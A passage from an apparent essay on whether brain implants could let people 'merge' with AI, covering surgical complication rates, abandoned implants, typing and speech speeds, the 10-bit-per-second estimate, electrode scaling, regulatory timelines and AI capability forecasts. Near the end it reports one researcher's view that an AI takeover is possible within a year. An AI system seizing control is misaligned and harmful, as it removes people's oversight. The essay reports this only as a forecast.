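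*Complications After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Jung, Chang and colleagues, 2022) is the best source on reoperation because it covers 426 patients of a single surgeon, followed for an average of 6.6 years. About 6% needed another operation because of a complication. Twelve patients had infections, and ten of them needed hardware removed. Four of the twelve infections came after a battery change, so even maintenance done away from the brain can lead to the loss of an implant. Complications became less common as the surgeon gained experience, which suggests that practice helps even if the worldwide bleeding rate has not changed.

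### How cortical implants differ

Xing and colleagues warn against treating DBS figures as rates for brain-computer interfaces, whose risks could be higher or lower. A Utah array goes only about 1.5 millimetres into the brain, while most DBS bleeds occur deeper, along the lead. Bullard and colleagues therefore think DBS figures may overstate the bleeding risk. In Cheyuo's review, 16% of bleeds occurred where the lead entered the brain. If a shallow implant carried only that part of the risk, its bleeding rate would be under 0.5%.

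But an array has about 100 needles, while DBS has one lead, and surgeons usually have to make a larger opening in the skull to place it. The array also goes into areas that people need for speaking or moving their hands. The post-mortem case with dead tissue under an array shows that damage can occur even at that shallow depth.

DBS bleeding rates come largely from people with Parkinson's disease, who tend to be older and have more vascular disease than other groups, according to *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*. In Freiburg, every patient who bled on the left side of the brain was at least 60. A healthy 30-year-old would probably have a lower risk of bleeding, though nobody has measured how much lower.

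A device that fits entirely into the skull could have a higher or lower infection risk than DBS. In DBS, 44% of the infections with a known location were around the pulse generator, and only 11% were along the lead in the brain. A device in the skull has no generator in the chest that could become infected. However, the closest match to such a device is probably NeuroPace's RNS, an epilepsy implant that sits in the skull and connects to electrodes on or in the brain. Rubin and colleagues cite a nine-year study in which 12.1% of 230 RNS patients had an infection at the implant site. That is two to four times the usual DBS rate, though over a long period.

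Devices that stay out of the brain tissue also carry risks. For electrodes under the dura, *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* gives rates of 1–3% for infection, 0–4% for bleeding with symptoms and under 1% for lasting deficits. The concern with Synchron's stent is that it could block a vein. Xing and colleagues report no blockages or clots in four people after 12 months, and eight mild side effects, mostly bruising. The participants took two anti-clotting drugs for three months and then aspirin for the rest of the year. Taking these drugs would be a new burden for a healthy person, though it is a small one for someone who is paralysed.

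### Taking an implant out and putting another in

The five BrainGate removals are some of the best evidence on what replacing a cortical array would involve. In every case, the arachnoid, one of the thin membranes around the brain, had grown over the array, so surgeons had to free the array before lifting it out. Three of the five removals went smoothly.

In a fourth case, a piece of tissue about 5 millimetres across and 1 millimetre thick came out stuck to the needles, and microscopy showed that it included the surface of the cortex. The woman returned to her usual activities the next day. In the fifth, the dura had stuck so firmly to the brain around the array that the surgeon judged it unsafe to remove all of two thin wires, and a later scan suggested that a short piece might still be there. Closing the hole left by the pedestal was also difficult in one person with a thin scalp and contributed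 to headaches.

DBS surgeons routinely replace hardware. When a device becomes infected, they usually remove all or part of it, give antibiotics and operate again later. Bullard and colleagues found that surgeons put the hardware back after 36% of infections and permanently removed the whole system after 21%.

This is only modestly encouraging for cortical arrays. Unlike a DBS lead, a recording electrode needs living neurons right beside it, and the previous array has already damaged the tissue there. If a piece of cortex came out with the old array, the neurons in it are gone. None of the human studies described here tested a second array in the same spot. The nearest case is one of the two people whose arrays Woeppel and colleagues examined. Surgeons had placed the first arrays too far back and implanted a second set two months later, but the paper does not report how the second set performed,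 and it would have been aimed at a different spot.

Surgeons could avoid the old site by placing the new implant in unused cortex a few millimetres away. That might work several times, but the hand and speech areas are small, and each move would use up more of them.

### When support ends

People can also lose the use of a working implant because nobody will maintain it. Second Sight made the Argus II, an implant that gave blind people a crude form of sight, and began to phase it out in 2019 as the company ran short of money. Fierce Biotech's *Second Sight's bionic eyes have gone obsolete while still implanted, report finds* says that more than 350 people were left without repairs or upgrades. One user, Barbara Campbell, lost the patches of light and dark she had been able to see when her implant beeped and shut down as she changed trains in a New York subway station (Science Friday).

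Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, lost a brain implant that still worked. Her seizures had been so unpredictable that she could not go to the supermarket alone, according to the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*. The implant, made by NeuroVista, recorded her brain activity and helped predict her seizures. She lived happily with it for three years, until NeuroVista ran out of funding in 2013 (downes.ca's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*). Doctors advised everyone in the trial to have the device removed. Leggett and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy hers, and she was the last participant to give it up. "I would have done anything to keep it," she said in a later interview, which jmason.ie (2024) quotes from MIT Technology Review.

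*The ethics of explantation* cites a report that most sponsors of brain implant trials do not pay to remove the device or to supply a rechargeable battery. It also describes a proposal by the ethicist Joseph Fins that anyone who implants a device in a trial should be obliged to provide and pay for the participant's continuing care. A Dutch ethics committee reviewing a brain-computer interface trial similarly asked that participants be able to keep their access afterwards at no cost (*To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*). A bankrupt company is unlikely to keep such a promise unless someone has set the money aside beforehand.

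Healthy users would have more trouble than patients getting insurers to pay for an implant's maintenance. American insurers may refuse to maintain a trial implant, even one that has helped a patient, because they say it is not "medically necessary" (*Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*). An implant bought to keep up with AI could hardly ever meet that test. But a healthy person who lost the implant would still be able to talk and type. By contrast, Xing and colleagues describe a woman in Utrecht who, for more than three years, could start a conversation only by using her implant. She stopped using it after seven and a half years, when she could no longer control it reliably.

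### Risk over a lifetime

Even a small risk per operation adds up if someone has to keep replacing an implant. If each operation carries a chance p of serious harm, the chance of serious harm at least once in n operations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose p is 2% and each implant lasts eight years. Someone who wanted an implant for 50 years would need the first operation and six replacements, and the lifetime risk would be 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%. If each implant lasted 20 years, they would need only three operations, and the risk would be about 6%.

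The 2% is only an illustration, and we can replace it with real figures from DBS. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review, reports a series of 1,087 patients in which infection followed 5% of first implantations and 2% of later operations. From Cheyuo's figures, about 1.4% of patients have a bleed that causes symptoms. Adding this to the infection rates gives a risk of roughly 6.4% for the first operation and 3.4% for each replacement. For permanent harm alone, 1% per operation is a reasonable figure.

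| Harm | Seven operations (8-year implant) | Three operations (20-year implant) |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative rate of 2% | 13% | 6% |
| Infection, or bleeding with symptoms | 24% | 13% |
| Permanent harm | 7% | 3% |

Apart from a higher infection rate for the first operation, these figures assume that every operation is equally dangerous, which is unlikely. Someone who started at 30 with an eight-year implant would have three of the seven operations after turning 60, when bleeding seems to be more common. The infection rate used for later operations may also be too low for cortical implants, because many DBS reoperations replace a battery or cable and don't involve the brain. If surgeons had to remove each old implant and insert the new one in separate operations, there would be 13 operations instead of seven, and the illustrative risk would rise from 13% to 23%. But shallower electrodes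 and younger patients would lower the risk.

A longer-lasting electrode helps only if everything attached to it lasts as well. In Jung's series, cables broke or came loose between three and ten years after surgery. *Fatigue fracture of a DBS extension cable* (Al Banna, Lalgudi Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that wore through after 20 years. A person who wanted to keep pace with AI might also upgrade to a better model long before the old implant failed. That person could need replacements more often than the eight-year schedule assumes, even with hardware that lasts for decades.

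### Why a healthy person might accept the risk

BrainGate tells participants that they will take a risk and get no personal benefit, but many do get something from taking part. When the man with unstoppable seizures was in hospital, doctors considered removing his array, but decided that another operation had no clear medical purpose and might cause more seizures. His family also said that he enjoyed contributing to research and would be sad to find the array gone. For someone who cannot speak or use a computer, an implant can restore an ability better than anything else can, and a 1% chance of permanent harm may be worth accepting.

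Implant surgery puts more at risk for a healthy person than for someone with paralysis, and so far it offers much less benefit. In a healthy person, a bleed in the hand area of the motor cortex would take away movement that a BrainGate participant had already lost. A healthy person can also use a phone and a keyboard instead, with no surgical risk.

Defenders of enhancement can reply that healthy people already choose cosmetic operations and laser eye surgery, and that some donate a kidney. If adults may take those risks for their appearance or for someone else's benefit, it is hard to see why they may not take one for a sharper mind. This is a good argument against a ban on principle, but a weaker one for going ahead now. People who choose an established operation can learn what it usually achieves and how often it goes wrong, while the first healthy people to get a brain implant would have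 no such record to consult. The choice might also be less free than it looks if Phoenix is right that people will give in once their colleagues have implants.

The danger would be real even for a small group of volunteers who accepted it to make AI safer, as kidney donors accept the risks of surgery to help a patient. If 300 volunteers each had one operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm, about three would be expected to suffer it, and the chance that none would is about 5%.

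## What an implant could add to a healthy person's abilities

The third premise behind merging is that an implant meaningfully extends what a person can already do with a voice, a keyboard and a screen. With today's implants, a healthy volunteer would probably speak and type more slowly through the device than by voice or by hand, but might move a cursor slightly faster than with a mouse.

### Mouse, keyboard and voice

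Implants come closest to ordinary performance in cursor control. Neuralink measures this with Webgrid, a game in which the player clicks on target squares in a grid. On a grid of 30 by 30 squares, each correct click carries log₂ 900 bits, so one correct click per second is about 9.8 bits per second. Able-bodied people typically reach 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, and several Neuralink participants have scored above that range, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

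The company's record of 11.32 is 13% to 42% higher than an ordinary mouse user's score, but this compares the best implant user with typical mouse users. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* gives 17.1 as the best score at Neuralink, on a slightly larger grid. That score was presumably set with a mouse, since it is far above the implant record.

Measured speed also depends on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for ordinary mouse use, depending on the pointing task. Comparing Neuralink's record with those figures would wrongly suggest that implants are twice as fast as a mouse.

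Hahn and colleagues measured aim on the BrainGate arrays using the decoding signal-to-noise ratio, which avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the details of the task. For the able-bodied volunteers, they measured where the cursor ended up after the first sweep of the mouse. The three best arrays, which belonged to two people, peaked above 4.5, compared with 6.29 for the mouse. If the error is at right angles to the target's direction, the first movement is about 13 degrees off course with the arrays and 9 with the mouse.

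The best implant user typed 22 words, or 110 characters, per minute, which Nature Asia puts at 81% of an able-bodied person's speed on a smartphone. The study's other participant typed less than half as fast. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* gives a lower smartphone speed of 115 characters per minute, which the best user nearly matched. But phone typing is a weak comparison for someone who has a keyboard, since an advanced typist manages 120 words per minute.

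Speech implants are also much slower than ordinary talk. They have reached 78 words per minute in tests, about half the ordinary pace, and 56 words per minute, about a third, in the home study by Card and colleagues.

Better software will narrow these gaps, but it may not make implants much faster than ordinary speech and typing. The implants decode attempts to move the mouth or fingers, so their speed is largely limited by the speed of those movements. A healthy user could save the short delay between the brain's command and the muscle's response, and could write silently or with both hands full. These abilities would be convenient, but they would fall far short of letting the user keep pace with AI.

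### What more electrodes buy

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes and D. Scott Phoenix hopes for a million, so it matters how quickly performance improves with their number. Hahn and colleagues tested this by discarding data. For each useful array, they picked 500 random subsets of electrodes of a given size, decoded the intended movement from each subset and averaged the results. They repeated this for sizes from 6 electrodes up to 96, or 192 in people with two arrays. Quality rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes n:

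Q(n) ≈ a + b · log₂ n

Here b is the improvement each time the number of electrodes doubles. That improvement stays the same, but each doubling requires adding twice as many electrodes as the last. Suppose an array with 96 electrodes scores 2.1, about the typical score, and gains 0.4 with each doubling (an illustrative figure). The first gain of 0.4 requires 96 more electrodes, and the tenth requires about 49,000 more. With 1,024 electrodes the score would be about 3.5, and matching the mouse would take about 137,000 electrodes.

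The real arrays varied widely in performance. When the team extrapolated the trend to 1,024 electrodes, four of the best arrays reached at least 70% of the mouse's score, but the weaker ones would need many orders of magnitude more electrodes to match it. For users with weaker arrays, finding out why the signal is poor would help more than adding electrodes.

Nobody has checked whether the trend holds beyond 192 electrodes, and the curve describes only how well a decoder can read movement direction. All the electrodes sat in one or two small patches of motor cortex, where neighbouring neurons probably carry overlapping information. Electrodes in other regions might add new information, such as what the person is looking at or whether they have noticed a mistake.

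Paradromics has reported a much higher rate, more than 200 bits per second. In *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*, Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2025) report that this is the highest rate yet for any BCI, and put surface electrodes at about 10 bits per second and devices inside a blood vessel at about 1. According to Paradromics, the total delay was 56 milliseconds, and the device still managed more than 100 bits per second with a delay of 11 milliseconds. But this was a preclinical test, with no person choosing what to send. It shows how much information the hardware can get out of a brain, and a person may not have 200 bits per second to express.

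### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second. They base this on how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key.

An advanced typist produces two words a second, or ten characters. A keyboard has dozens of keys, which might suggest five or six bits per character, but English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Its real information content is about one bit per character, so the typist transmits

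2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

In other words, the typist could have produced any of about 1,000 (2¹⁰) different strings in that second. Typists rely on text being predictable and slow down sharply when it is random.

Zheng and Meister collected similar figures from very different activities:

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
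| Typing English | 120 words per minute | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's Cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Following spoken English | 160 words per minute | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | Reading speed | 28–45 |
| Recognising an object | Half a second per object | 30–50 |

The Rubik's Cube is the most useful case because it separates taking in information from moving the hands. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking at the cube and about 7.3 turning it. If the hands were much slower than the mind, looking should have taken far less time than turning.

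The senses deliver about a billion bits per second, and a single neuron in the cortex can transmit around 10. Zheng and Meister can't explain why a whole person's throughput is no higher than one neuron's. Part of the reason seems to be that people pursue one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

If the estimate is right, it weakens the complaint about slow output that started the case for merging. A person can send information no faster than they can think or than the channel can transmit. For someone who types 40 words per minute, or about 3 bits per second, the channel probably is the limit, but talking already removes it. Zheng and Meister call the feeling of having far more to say than speech can convey "the Musk illusion". They predict that Musk would communicate through his own implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest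 that he could use a telephone instead.

### How firm the estimate is

The rate depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits per second for speech at the level of its sounds and about 13 at the level of its words. The two estimates are compatible, because a listener who only wants the message can ignore much of what distinguishes one sound from another. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) gives a lower capacity, 3 to 4 bits per second, for the process that selects what to attend to.

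The rate at which people process information may not be fixed either. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* reports that people following a moving target processed more information per second as the task became harder, whereas early reaction-time experiments suggested a constant rate regardless of difficulty.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, whom Zimmer (2024) interviewed, objected that the estimate leaves out unconscious control of movement, such as keeping one's balance. Including it would raise the total a great deal. He still found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for instructing an AI.

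A deeper objection is that all these measurements captured only what people expressed through their bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the brain without reaching behaviour. He says only experiments can settle how fast it is, but doubts that it is orders of magnitude faster than behaviour. Brain rhythms have similar frequencies across mammals whose brains differ thousands of times in volume, possibly because their muscles work at similar speeds. A brain that evolved to control a body at that speed had little use for intentions a thousand times faster.

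Even if the stream exists, it would include words and movements the person has not chosen. A word can be active in the brain as one of several candidates, and a movement can be half prepared and then cancelled. Jiang argues that such activity becomes communication only when the person recognises and confirms it. Better recording therefore gives the user more to approve, and approval is slow because it takes conscious attention. An AI could act on unapproved activity and would sometimes be right, but it would be acting on its interpretation of the person's brain activity instead of the person's decision.

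Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, accepts that decisions are slow but argues that fast implants can still be useful. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a licence plate. Recovering 10 bits per second of intention may likewise take a very detailed recording.

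He also imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each throw conveys one bit, but nobody would enjoy the game if a robot threw the ball and the player only said "left". Angle sells implants, but his point about what paralysed people might want from one is fair. It is a weaker reason for a healthy person to get an implant, because they already have the rich experience he describes.

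These corrections don't support the idea that people have a vast untapped capacity for output. If the true limit is 50 bits per second, the top of the range in the table, an implant could be almost four times as fast as talking, counted at the level of words. Musk's peak figure of 100 bits per second would make it less than eight times as fast. People who write for a living would welcome a fourfold gain, but it would barely narrow the gap with a machine that exchanges trillions of bits.

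### Sending information in

A better memory or sudden knowledge of a subject would require an implant that writes to the brain, but today's stimulation produces only simple sensations. It can produce the feelings of touch already described, and current in the visual system makes people see spots of light, called phosphenes. Angle describes implants that produce about 100 phosphenes, but concedes that a spoken description of the scene is probably more useful to a blind person for now. Zheng and Meister write that after decades of work on implants in the eye, every recipient is still legally blind.

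A hundred spots of light would add little to a healthy person's sight, since a healthy eye has a million nerve fibres. A touch signal from an AI might be useful as a private alert, but a vibrating watch already provides one.

To send an idea to a brain, an engineer would have to know which neurons represent it in that particular brain, and, as Bostrom pointed out, brains have no standard format. The implant would then have to activate those neurons in the right pattern without setting off their neighbours. At the density of mouse cortex, about 360 neurons lie within 100 micrometres of a contact, and an engineer can't freely select which of them a pulse of current activates. For the idea to last, the pulses would also have to change the connections between neurons so that the idea fitted with what the person already knew.

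Skills are harder still to transfer. In Jiang's example, a pattern of brain activity copied from one pianist would have to match the recipient's hands, muscle control, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, all of which come from years of practice with one particular body. He thinks stimulation could speed up learning by giving richer feedback, but he does not expect it to replace practice. He leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas could be written directly.

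The 10-bit estimate also matters for input. At Ramez Naam's fourth level, a person could discuss *Moby-Dick* without having read it. The novel has about 1.2 million characters, or 1.2 million bits at one bit per character, and reading it takes 7 to 12 hours at the rates in the table. If the brain itself limits reading to that speed, an implant that fed in the text would take just as long. To be faster, the implant would have to bypass the process by which people understand a text and directly make the changes in the brain's wiring that reading would have produced, and nobody knows how to do that.

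### Memory and thinking

The best evidence for enhancement comes from people with epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes leave electrodes in a patient's brain for days or weeks to find where seizures start, and many patients agree to take memory tests in the meantime.

In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (2018), Ezzyat and colleagues had 25 such patients learn lists of words. Software monitored each patient's brain activity and stimulated the side of the temporal lobe when it predicted that the patient would forget a word. Recall improved by about 15%. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), Hampson and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories, with patterns modelled on each patient's own neural activity. Short-term memory for images improved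 by about 37% in a small group of patients.

Stimulation can also do harm. In *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory* (2016), Jacobs and colleagues delivered a steady train of pulses to the hippocampus or a neighbouring region in 49 patients and found that it impaired their memory. Whether stimulation improves or worsens memory apparently depends on the timing, pattern and location of the pulses.

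There is also some evidence that an implant can speed up thinking. In *Thalamic deep brain stimulation in traumatic brain injury* (2023), Schiff and colleagues stimulated a relay deep in the brain in five people with lasting problems after a head injury. On average, they became about 32% faster at a test of connecting numbers and letters in alternating order.

These gains are meaningful for patients and show that an implant can affect more than movement and sensation, but they are weak evidence about healthy people. Epilepsy and head injuries often damage memory and attention, so the implants may have been restoring a function that a healthy person has in full. Ezzyat's system worked by catching lapses, so someone with fewer lapses has less to gain. With a 15% improvement, someone who would have remembered 10 words would remember 11 or 12, and writing the words down works better and requires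 no surgery. None of the four studies tested whether people reasoned better or had better ideas, which the power argument depends on.

### The cost in tissue

More ambitious implants have to connect to more neurons, and every electrode pushed into the brain destroys some. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about ways to increase human intelligence, calls the number of neurons destroyed per neuron connected the "butcher number".

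One of Paradromics' wires is 40 micrometres thick and reaches 1.5 millimetres into the cortex, so it takes up the space of about 160 neurons at the density found in mice. Many of them will be pushed aside and survive. If half die and the wire records from two neurons, the butcher number (neurons killed per neuron recorded) is roughly 40.

For a few hundred wires this is a small loss, some tens of thousands of cells out of 80 billion. But if B neurons die for each one connected, an implant can never connect to more than 1/(1 + B) of the neurons in a region, because connecting that many kills all the others. For B = 40 the limit is about 2.4%, and the person would lose the use of that region long before the implant reached it. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports that participants judged current butcher numbers unacceptably high for scaling up to the whole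 brain.

Engineers can lower the butcher number. If a shaft of the same size carried 16 contacts along its length, as Neuralink's threads do, and each contact picked up two different neurons, the number would drop to between 2 and 3. Thinner threads would reduce it further, and living neurons that grow into the brain might avoid most of the damage. Still, each doubling of electrodes adds the same small improvement in decoding and roughly doubles the number of neurons lost.

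An electrode displaces tissue that a patient with paralysis may have little use for, but that a healthy person already uses. To benefit that person, the implant has to be more useful than the cells it displaces.

### The optimists' reply, and a way to test it

Optimists answer that all these measurements come from beginners. Nobody has grown up with an implant or used one for decades, and brains adapt well to new channels. Liu and Schieber's monkeys needed only about two weeks to master their four-unit cursor. Decoders also improve, as the first Neuralink participant's recovery in performance showed.

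Both points are true, but they mostly concern the channel. A better decoder makes fewer mistakes about what the user intends, and practice makes the intention easier to read, but neither is evidence that people form intentions any faster. Angle offers a more interesting possibility. The brain must hold compressed versions of what it perceives somewhere between the senses and the decision, and an implant that reached them might produce a rich experience with far less data. Nobody has yet found a place in the brain where this works.

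An experiment could separate the two limits. People who can speak and use their hands would practise with an implant for months, then direct an AI agent through a set of tasks by voice and keyboard, by implant alone, and with all three, in random order. Judges would score the results without knowing which method was used.

The researchers would also switch off a random half of the electrodes in some sessions, then three quarters, much as Hahn's team did with old recordings. If people's output kept rising as electrodes were added and passed their fastest speaking speed, Musk would be right that the channel had been the limit. If decoding kept improving but output levelled off near speaking speed, the limit would be how fast people think.

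Testing memory would be simpler. The implant would stimulate while the volunteer learned some lists but not others, without the volunteer knowing which, and the team would test recall a day and a month later. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the team would need about (2.8/d)² people, where d is the average improvement divided by its standard deviation across people. A moderate effect (d = 0.5) would require about 31 people, and a small one (d = 0.2) about 196.

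No ethics committee is likely to approve brain surgery on 31 healthy people for this. Patients with epilepsy are the nearest substitute, since many speak and type normally and already have electrodes for medical reasons. But the electrodes usually stay in for only weeks, and the optimists' argument depends on months of practice. The first fair test may have to wait for people who receive a permanent implant for epilepsy and agree to let researchers use it for something else.

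## Whether implants could arrive in time, and the case for delaying AI

The fourth premise behind merging requires, in part, that implants arrive before AI has left people far behind. The usual route for a new implant is long. A company runs a pivotal trial in patients, gets approval to treat them, and builds up a safety record as more of them receive the device. It would normally wait until then to test the device in healthy people and seek approval for that use.

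Neuralink is still near the start of the path to wide use. The FDA allowed its first human trial in May 2023. That month Victor Krauthamer, a former FDA division head, said of reaching wide use, "It usually takes years," according to Fortune (2023). Neuralink put its first implant in a person in January 2024 and got permission for its pivotal trial in November 2026, three and a half years after the FDA allowed the first trial. Contrary Research reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once the technology has proved consistently safe in patients.

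### How long earlier implants took

The surgeon William House first put a cochlear implant in a patient in 1961, and the FDA approved one for adults in 1984. Modern deep brain stimulation began in Grenoble in 1987. The FDA approved it for tremor in 1997 and for Parkinson's disease in 2002. NeuroPace's RNS, the epilepsy implant that sits in the skull, began its pivotal trial in 2005 and won approval in 2013.

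China has moved much faster. Neuracle's NEO system, which rests on top of the dura, went into its first patient in October 2023, and the Chinese regulator approved it in March 2026 for people paralysed by spinal cord injuries. So approval no longer has to take the decades that cochlear implants needed, at least for a device that stays out of the brain tissue.

But all these approvals were for patients. Cochlear implants have been on the American market for 42 years and deep brain stimulation for 29, and neither is approved for making healthy people more capable.

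Silicone breast implants may be a better precedent, because most of the people who get them are healthy. Surgeons began using them in the 1960s. In 1992 the FDA barred them from most cosmetic operations over safety concerns, and in 2006 it allowed them again on condition that two manufacturers each follow about 40,000 women for ten years. A regulator might therefore approve a brain implant for healthy people before anyone has ten-year data, but it might also restrict it for a decade or more after a safety scare.

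American doctors may use an approved device for purposes the FDA has not reviewed, so a willing surgeon could put a paralysis implant in a healthy person soon after the device is approved. A few people could get implants early this way, but this would produce little evidence about whether the implants helped them.

The following timetable is a rough guess, counted in years from late 2026. It assumes that each step begins after the previous one ends, though a company could overlap some of them.

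| Step | Fast | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal trial for paralysis | 2.5 | 4 |
| Review and approval | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wider medical use | 2 | 5 |
| Trials in healthy people | 2 | 7 |
| Review and approval for healthy people | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 7.5 (mid-2034) | 18 (late 2044) |

Even the timeline in the slower column may be too short, because it starts from an enhancement that is already worth testing. Neuralink's current implant only reads intended movements, and a device that improved reasoning would probably need a new feasibility trial.

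### What the LINK trial can show

Neuralink's pivotal trial, LINK, is for adults with severe paralysis from ALS. Silverman explains that participants must also meet the study's other requirements and pass screening. The company did not announce how many people it wants to enrol or how long the study will run. Faisal (2026) reports in *Neuralink Wins FDA Approval for First US Pivotal Brain-Implant Trial* that enrolment is open and more American sites should follow.

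Neuralink's pivotal trial will follow participants for 24 months after implantation, according to a machine-made news summary, AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). The trial will measure how well people control digital devices by thought, and how safe and reliable the implant is over that time.

Two years of follow-up is long enough to catch the kind of early failure that Neuralink's first participant had, but not to show whether an implant lasts ten years. If LINK enrolled 50 people and none of their implants failed, that would be 100 years of use in total, which would put the failure rate below about 3% a year. At a constant 3%, about 74% of implants would survive a decade. But LINK couldn't show whether the rate stays constant, because wear that begins in year five would not have started.

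Following the same people for longer would be of limited help, because ALS usually kills within two to five years of the first symptoms. Few of LINK's participants are likely to be alive after ten years, whatever state their implants are in.

Neuralink's feasibility trials will run longer, though none is planned to last ten years. The first, PRIME, measures complications at 12 months as its main result and keeps recording them for up to 72 months, according to Syfrah's copy of the registry entry. ALS News Today's *Trial of brain-computer interface device for ALS now enrolling* describes an 18-month main study followed by 20 visits over five years. PRIME is small, with 15 participants according to Veeva, and it excludes smokers and anyone with a psychiatric disorder. Syfrah lists the speech trial at up to 48 months, and Syfrah (2025) shows the British trial ending in February 2031.

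### How far AI could move in the same two years

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

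One participant's 24 months in LINK would hold

24 / 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings, or a factor of 2^6.7 ≈ 100.

If the trend held for two years, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If doubling took a year instead, the horizon would grow only fourfold over the same period.

A time horizon a hundred times longer would not mean an AI a hundred times cleverer. The tasks used to measure it are mostly software tasks, and models have improved most where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. It also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness matters to the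 merger debate because judgement is what people are supposed to contribute to a joint system. It may not last, though, and an AI with weak judgement can still do most of a programmer's job.

The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has grown far more slowly. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected half a century of published recordings and found that the number had doubled roughly every seven years. At that rate, it would grow by 22% in the two years in which AI's time horizon might grow a hundredfold.

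Researchers have since exceeded the trend in animals. In 2021 a team at Rockefeller University recorded about a million neurons at once in mice, but it used a microscope and neurons engineered to glow. Human implants have stayed close to the old pace. BrainGate began in 2004 with arrays of about 100 electrodes, and Neuralink's first participant received 1,024 in 2024, or one doubling every six years. At that rate, reaching the million connections that Phoenix hopes for would take about another 60 years.

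That rate could change, and a company with enough money could make a big jump in one product. But if the pattern Hahn and colleagues found holds, decoding would improve much less than you'd expect from the number of electrodes.

### Forecasts of advanced AI

AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to internal evidence from one leading developer. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that AI capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the previous year as in the year before. Outsiders can't easily judge the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR describes the uncertainty as significant.

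Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR but did not work on the assessment, argues that simply extrapolating the acceleration gives superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reacted almost as strongly. It forecasts when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the member who expected this soonest gave a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 10 November all the group's forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI development.

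Others are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also says there are many sceptics.

These forecasts change a lot. In April 2026, one forecaster's middle estimate for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months of new evidence (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admit that their method had an obvious weakness, because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite horizon would.

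The group has also compared its earlier scenario, AI 2027, with actual events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that progress was at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, then raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

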